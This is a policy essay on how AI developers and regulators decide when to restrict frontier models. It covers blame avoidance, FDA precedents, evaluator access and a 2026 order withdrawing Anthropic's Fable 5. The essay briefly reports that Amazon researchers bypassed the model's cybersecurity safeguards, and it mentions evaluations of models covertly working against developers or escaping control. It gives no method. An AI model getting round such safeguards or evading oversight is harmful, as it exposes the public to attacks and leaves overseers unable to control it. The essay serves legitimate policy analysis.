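On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company that broke it would face embarrassment but no fine. In a coalition letter to Senate leaders before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its cosignatories wrote that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow, and asked for mandatory independent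 audits and government-set standards.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI cited its commitments under the accord when it announced its first embedded assessors in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, OpenAI gives them access to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. They can also talk to some of the staff responsible.

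This is much more access than evaluators usually get when they test a nearly finished model from outside. They may see a warning that staff dismissed, or notice that a test ended early. However, OpenAI still decides whether a model has reached High or Critical capability, and none of the four assignments that ITPro describes includes that decision. Apollo is looking at whether models might covertly work against their developers, METR at alignment and monitoring, Transluce at OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire at what happens inside models during training. Their work could still reveal a misclassification.

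OpenAI also controls evaluators' access. Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that they can't read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

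OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask. But an employee with doubts about a test result is unlikely to raise them if the company has to be told first, and an outsider can't discover those doubts by examining a model.

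On 30 September, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in decisions. The weight given to findings matters most for the threshold. An evaluator may persuade a developer that the chance of a dangerous capability is 20% rather than 5%, but if the developer's threshold is 25%, it would clear the model either way.

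Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a shared body to test leading models before release. It would resemble FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that AI companies would pay for the body, but most of its board would be independent technical experts. At first, companies would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the process worked, passing the test could become a condition of selling a model in the United States.

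When companies pay an evaluator jointly, no single company can replace it after a bad result. The companies could still all prefer a lenient evaluator, so government oversight would be important. But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning to set up their own standards body without government oversight.

### Government review before release

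The US government already reviews some models before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary process in which developers give the agencies access for up to 30 days. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the process ran for its first two months without published criteria, and that the White House then said it would keep the framework secret.

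De Mooy accepts that officials should review such models, but wants them to publish the standard that triggers a review while keeping the tests classified. American export controls have worked this way for decades, with public limits on things like the strength of encryption. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass them. But if the standard is secret, a developer can't tell whether officials have made a mistake or have a lower threshold than its own.

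Several proposals for a larger government role differ in who has to act if the evidence is unclear. OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but not to approve or block releases. Officials could improve the evidence, but the developer would still use its own threshold to decide whether to release a model.

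Two members of the House of Representatives introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Under the bill, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. The deadline limits the harm a slow review can do to developers and users, but an understaffed agency could clear a dangerous model by default.

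Anthropic's draft bill would make it harder for the government to intervene. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says registered outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to stop the model, but would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

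The $20 billion harm in the running example is easily large enough for the bill to apply, so the bill's effect would depend on how likely the harm had to be. If a judge required the harm to be more likely than not, the government couldn't stop a model with a 29.6% chance of the capability, although even the developer in the example would designate that model voluntarily. A standard this high would protect companies from arbitrary orders but leave them most decisions about uncertain models.

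Anthropic's earlier policy framework proposed stronger penalties than the state laws have. It called for fines that are tied to a company's worldwide revenue and increase with repeated violations, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. Congress was still working on its own legislation at the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a redraft of one House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would override only state AI laws that are less strict.

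### The November 2026 hazard-scale proposal

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes that federal agencies and national laboratories, instead of developers, define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The US already does much the same for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The agencies and national laboratories would have six months to publish the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

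Under a common scale, a company could no longer reduce its duties by writing a vaguer framework. Two companies' decisions about similar models would also be easier to compare. But the proposal doesn't specify how sure anyone has to be before placing a model at a given level. If the developer made that judgement and a higher level cost it $60 million more, it would still have a reason to choose the lower one.

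The proposal would place federal examiners inside the leading companies, as the government does at large banks and nuclear power plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, and could test whether the safeguards matched the danger while the company was still building the model. Unlike OpenAI's assessors, they would not depend on the company for access. They would be restricted to national security risks and have no say in ordinary business decisions. The proposal includes no deadline for their reviews and no way for a company to appeal, so developers and users would have less protection against over-designation than under the American AI Security Act.

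Its penalties apply to AI in high-risk military and intelligence work. Contractors would have to disclose known risks and the limits of their tests. A company could be held liable for resulting harm if it knowingly hid serious risks, recklessly disregarded warning signs or misrepresented what its system could do. A penalty for concealment is much better than a charge for designation, because a company can avoid it by being candid. On its own, it could still reward a company for not testing, since a company can't conceal results it doesn't have. Examiners who could run their own tests would make it harder for a company to stay ignorant. But the penalties wouldn't cover the developer in the hospital example, because it sold its model to the public, not the military.

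## Visible and invisible errors: what regulators are blamed for

An official who decides whether a company may release a model doesn't lose sales if she restricts it, or pay damages if she clears it and an attack follows. But legislators, journalists and the public can blame her for a mistake if they find out about it.

According to a common argument, the public usually finds out about only one of the two kinds of error a regulator can make. If a regulator permits something harmful, there are identifiable victims, and journalists can trace their injuries to the decision. If the regulator blocks something useful, the people it would have helped seldom learn what they lost. A regulator who wants to avoid blame will therefore block too much. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), says that patients who die for want of an unapproved drug lie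 in an "invisible graveyard".

FDA Commissioner Alexander Schmidt made a similar complaint in the 1970s, as Seidman reported in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977). Schmidt said that Congress had held so many hearings to criticise drug approvals that the agency had not tried to count them, but he could not find one in the FDA's history about a failure to approve a drug. Officials can also earn credit for blocking a drug. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market, received a medal from President Kennedy after the drug caused severe birth defects abroad.

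### Blame in place of money

The formula for the developer's threshold also works for an official if the cost shares measure blame instead of money. Let a be the share of the designation cost that people notice and hold against her, and b the share of the averted harm that they would hold against her if she missed the capability. Her threshold is then (a/b) × (D/H).

In the running example, D is $200 million and H is $20 billion, so society's threshold is 1%. Suppose people would blame the official for 50% of the harm from a missed capability but only 1% of the cost of designation, because most of those who bear that cost never connect it with her. Her threshold is then 0.02%, so she would designate a model with a one in 5,000 chance of having the capability. At that probability, society spends $200 million to prevent an expected $4 million of harm.

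Few officials care only about blame. If she also counted everyone's actual losses, at half the weight she gives to blame, her threshold would be 0.51%. She would still be too cautious, but only about models with a probability between 0.51% and 1%.

In "The Politics of Blame Avoidance" (1986), the classic account of this motive, the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. Besides blocking things, politicians can avoid blame by passing a decision to someone else, sharing it among so many people that nobody stands out, or adopting a rule that leaves them no choice. According to Seidman, one FDA official said that the agency sought outside advice as a way of "broadening responsibility". An official who fears blame for both kinds of error may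 therefore prefer to leave the classification to the developer, as the laws in California and New York do.

### What the 1962 drug rules cost

Before 1962, an American drug company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. After the thalidomide disaster, Congress also required proof that the drug worked, gave the FDA control over human trials and removed the deadline for its decisions.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure what patients lost as a result. He counted drugs made from a chemical that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the new rules, he fitted a statistical model to the years 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending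 on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. For the years after 1962, the model predicted about 41 a year, so he attributed the whole shortfall of about 25 a year to the rules. A comparison with Britain was consistent with this. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971.

Losing 25 drugs a year would do no harm if none of them worked. Peltzman used doctors' behaviour to test whether new drugs worked. If companies had been selling useless drugs by exaggerating their benefits, doctors would have learned from experience and prescribed them less. But demand for new drugs was about the same four years after launch as it was at the start. By Seidman's summary of the results, the rules saved patients about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs and cost them $350 million to $450 million through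 fewer new drugs, less information and weaker competition. Peltzman compared the net loss to a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases.

### Objections to Peltzman

Peltzman defended his findings at a Senate hearing in 1973. The FDA had told the same committee that the fall in new drugs began before 1962. That was true, but Peltzman's model already accounted for nearly all of the earlier fall, from 63 drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the new rules. The FDA also argued that he should have counted only important drugs, and that these had arrived at a steady rate for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the agency's judgement of importance was highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of its list did show a significant change.

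A more serious objection was that sales don't show whether a drug works. Peltzman argued that a drug with merit ought to find buyers. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who led the hearings, then cited a drug that doctors prescribed often even though most experts thought it should rarely be used. If useless drugs also sell, and doctors are slow to notice, the rules may have saved patients much more than $100 million a year. Peltzman's forecast also relied on only 15 yearly observations. An economist who worked for a government review panel later concluded that the evidence didn't support a firm judgement about the rules' overall effect on consumers.

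Senator Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans couldn't get. Peltzman refused because he was not a pharmacologist and much of the loss came from drugs that nobody had developed. His answer was reasonable, but it didn't persuade Nelson. The pharmacologist William Wardell did better because he could point to particular drugs on sale in Britain. In 1974, an FDA official withdrew the agency's claim that Americans were missing nothing of value.

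Peltzman measured the effects of a law, not the motives of the officials who applied it, so his study doesn't show that blame caused the loss. Evidence about their motives is mixed. In the early 1970s, FDA leaders sidelined medical officers who treated drug companies as adversaries. According to Seidman, a government investigation found in 1977 that the leaders had used improper methods but had acted from their own belief that the agency should make approval easier. Members of Congress attacked them for it. Leaders who wanted only to avoid blame for bad drugs would not have sidelined the medical officers.

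### One error rate for every disease

A drug trial can make a useless drug look effective by chance. Researchers call this a false positive, although approving a bad drug corresponds to missing a capability in an AI model, which is a false negative. By convention, drug trials limit the chance of a false positive to 2.5%.

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what the limit should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases. They used data on the death and disability each disease causes to estimate the harm from approving a drug that doesn't work and from rejecting one that does. Then they looked for the trial design with the lowest expected harm.

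For pancreatic cancer, the best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual one. A patient who will soon die without treatment loses little by trying a drug that fails, but may lose years of life if the agency rejects one that works. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best limit was between 1.2% and 1.5%. The usual limit is therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer. An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), put the best limit at 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

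Fear of blame would make regulators too strict, so it can explain the result for pancreatic cancer but not the one for prostate cancer. Habit may explain both. Montazerhodjat and Lo say that drug researchers took the conventional error rates from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where a wrong rejection wastes some good products but does not lead to a patient's death. The results also depend on how Montazerhodjat and Lo valued each outcome. They assumed, for instance, that every ineffective drug has harmful side effects, and the best limits would be higher if those effects were milder.

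A single probability threshold for every AI capability would cause the same problem. If designation always costs society $200 million, the best threshold is 20% for a capability that could cause $1 billion of harm and 0.02% for one that could cause $1 trillion. A uniform threshold of 1% would be 20 times too strict in the first case and 50 times too lax in the second. An official who applied it would make both kinds of error even if they weren't trying to avoid blame.

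### Officials who avoid complaints

Two economic models predict that officials will often be too generous. In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003), an agency relies on complaints from the people it deals with to learn whether its staff are doing a good job. But people complain only about mistakes that hurt them. A guilty suspect, for example, has no reason to report that a police officer failed to arrest him (Chicago Booth, *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective*, 2005). Officials can therefore avoid trouble by giving people what they want. Agencies may respond by ignoring even justified complaints, or by taking too long over decisions.

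*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2009) applies a similar idea to the American state commissions that regulate electricity prices. A power company knows its costs better than the commission does. If the commission cuts prices when costs have risen, the company can publicly expose the mistake, but it keeps quiet about a mistake in its favour. Commissioners who doubt their own judgement are often generous, because a generous mistake is unlikely to damage their reputations.

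Leaver tested this by comparing commissions whose members serve terms of different lengths. Commissioners with longer terms should worry less about what future employers think of them, and so be more willing to review prices when costs are falling. If power companies were instead winning commissioners over with favours, longer terms should make reviews rarer, because a company would have longer to benefit from each favour. The data supported the first prediction. In a 2007 version of the paper, Leaver estimated that an extra year in the term was associated with prices about 0.07 cents lower per kilowatt-hour, or roughly $7 a year for a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours.

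An AI developer is in much the same position as the power company. It knows more about its model than an official does, and it will protest if she restricts a harmless model but has no reason to if she clears a dangerous one. Drug companies can protest too, but the FDA also faced injured patients whose doctors could often identify the drug they had taken. Whether officials are too strict or too lenient depends on which of their mistakes someone can detect and has a reason to publicise.

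### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its counterpart for vetted users, three days after their release. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards and told the company.

On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, Fortune (2026) reported.

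The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

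*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, called the step unprecedented. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it had long held that using software over the internet is not an export. The order relied on the department's powers over emerging technologies essential to national security and over items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

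On 26 June, the department allowed some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

### What the government and Anthropic said

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. He wrote that a trusted partner had found the bypass, and that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, but he had refused (Fortune (2026)). Sacks also found it inconsistent for Anthropic to promote Mythos as a dangerous cyberweapon and then deny that a way around its safeguards was serious, according to Newswav's *US Govt’s export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix*. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a senior official had told Politico that the controls were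 "a last resort" and that "our hands were tied".

On the evening of 12 June, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had said that the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that no developer could release a new model if a narrow bypass were enough to justify a recall. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

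Over the next two weeks, Anthropic compared Fable's results with those of other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models found the same flaws. Fable had also shown how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and all eight other models tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It admitted that the filter would also block harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

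### Blame, precaution or politics

Blame avoidance could explain why officials acted so quickly. If an attack had come before Jassy's call, they could have said that nobody had told them about the bypass. After the call, they could no longer say that, because the head of one of the world's largest companies had warned a Cabinet secretary. Suppose people would have blamed officials for 2% of the harm before the call and 50% after it, and for 20% of the designation cost in both cases. In the running example, the officials' threshold would have fallen from 10% to 0.4%.

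But a warning from Amazon was also good evidence of danger, so officials who cared only about the public would have become more cautious too. The order also exposed the officials who issued it to blame, because it took a popular product from people who already had it. Officials who mainly wanted to avoid complaints, like those in Leaver's model, would have left Fable on sale.

Precaution is at least as good an explanation. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a displacement argument, but the demonstration only set a lower bound on what someone could do with the bypass. On 12 June, officials could not know whether a skilled attacker would get much further. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* relays a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. If true, this would have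 been a strong reason to act quickly, but the evidence behind the suspicion was unclear.

A rough calculation shows how likely the danger had to be to justify the suspension. Suppose the bypass might have exposed the capability in the running example, with its $20 billion of harm spread evenly over two years. If it did, an 18-day suspension would prevent about $490 million of that harm. Users still had Anthropic's older models, so suppose the suspension cost each of 200 million people 50 cents on average, or $100 million in total. The suspension was worthwhile only if the chance that the bypass exposed the capability was above about 20%. Officials might reasonably have believed that on the first day, but it would have been much harder to believe once testers had seen weaker models produce the same results. Issuing the order is therefore easier to defend than keeping it in place for 18 days.

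Some observers suspected a political motive. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted speculation that the government was targeting the company. Tom's Hardware reported that Sacks denied any connection. The government was also worried about at least one other developer, which, according to Mayer Brown, released its new models first to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. But a request is much milder than an order, and the government had published neither the order nor its reasons when Just Security's article appeared.

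Officials probably acted out of precaution, and Jassy's personal warning helps explain why they acted within a day. The evidence for a political motive is weaker, though nobody can rule it out without the government's own records. The order was broad largely because it relied on export controls, which apply to foreigners, and a company that can't identify them has to shut everyone out.

The new filter is the best evidence of blame avoidance, by both the government and Anthropic. If Anthropic is right that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, the filter prevents almost no harm and makes Fable worse for programmers. But it gave both sides a fix they could announce.

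### Which error people notice in AI

People often notice when officials block useful AI, whereas the drug argument assumes that such losses go unnoticed. Users are told when Fable blocks a request, and they can post a screenshot. Customers can complain together or go to court, as one did within weeks of the June order. People who lose a model they have been using also know what they are missing, unlike a patient whose drug nobody developed.

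A missed capability can be much harder to notice, because harm like the hospital's is difficult to trace to a model. Even if investigators trace it, the public may blame only the criminal. Seidman observed that the preference for identifiable victims can also lead to too little protection. Governments will spend almost anything to rescue a trapped miner but comparatively little per life saved on making mines safer. Victims of a missed capability are like the miners whom better safety rules would have saved, because nobody can identify them when the official makes her decision.

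| | People are likely to notice when | People are unlikely to notice when |
|---|---|---|
| **Over-designation** | Officials restrict a model that people already use, or users see refusals | Officials delay an unreleased model, or the losers never used it, such as patients waiting for a drug |
| **Missed capability** | An attack is large enough for a full investigation, or someone had warned officials | Attacks are small, the attacker's records are gone, or the public blames only the criminal |

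Even when users notice a restriction, they usually see only how it hurts them and can't tell whether it was a mistake. Their complaints are enough to get an official into trouble, and she may receive as many about a correct designation as about a false positive.

The regulator's threshold for designation may therefore be too high for common crimes and too low for rare catastrophes. Suppose people blame her for 20% of the cost of designation. If they would blame her for only 2% of the harm from ordinary hacking, her threshold for hacking is ten times society's, which is too lenient. If they would blame her for 80% of the harm from a pandemic, her threshold for biological weapons is a quarter of society's, which is too strict.

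Officials also face blame for letting their country fall behind in AI. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would rescind its predecessor's AI export rule because the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security. A country's position in AI is easy to follow because anyone can look up which company has the best model. If people reacted to a designation that cost the country $200 million as though it had cost $1 billion, a would be 5. Even an official who expected 80% of the blame for a catastrophe would then have a threshold more than six times society's.

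### Records that would expose the hidden error

Outsiders learned the effects of the FDA's decisions by looking at countries that had decided differently. Birth defects in Europe showed that Kelsey had been right about thalidomide, and the drugs sold in Britain showed what American patients were missing. This method works less well for dangerous AI capabilities, because an attacker can use a model that is legal in one country to harm people in another. But comparison can still help reveal over-designation. If more laboratories apply for trusted access than a developer can admit, the developer could choose among the qualified ones by lot. Comparing the work of the two groups a year later would show how much the restriction had held back those left out.

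A regulator could also ask independent specialists to review a random sample of blocked requests and count the harmless ones. On the day it imposes a restriction, it could record its reasons and what evidence would lead it to lift the restriction. Such a record from 12 June would have shown whether officials still had a good reason to keep Fable offline after the tests on other models.

A scoring system that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others might help. According to Anthropic, it would rate a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would need, and how easily people could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on the first measure. But the companies drafting the system have an interest in low scores, so somebody else should do the scoring.

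To find missed capabilities, police and hospitals would have to ask after every serious attack whether the attacker had used an AI model, and developers would have to keep their logs long enough to check. If a developer kept logs only for the 30 days Anthropic required for Fable, they might be gone by the time a hospital discovered an intruder after two months. Keeping all logs for longer would reduce users' privacy, but a developer could keep only the conversations its filters had flagged.

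A regulator could also use newer tools to retest some of the models it had cleared. If it had cleared 100 models, retested 20 chosen at random and found the capability in two, it could estimate that it had missed the capability in about ten of the 100. The estimate would be rough, but the regulator could make it before anyone used a missed capability in an attack.

As with money, an official's threshold depends on the ratio of the share of the designation cost she is blamed for to the share of the harm she is blamed for. Publishing records of only one kind of error could therefore move her threshold further from society's. If she were blamed for 20% of the designation cost and 2% of the harm, a report on wrongly blocked requests that raised her share of the designation cost to 40% would double her threshold from 10% to 20%.
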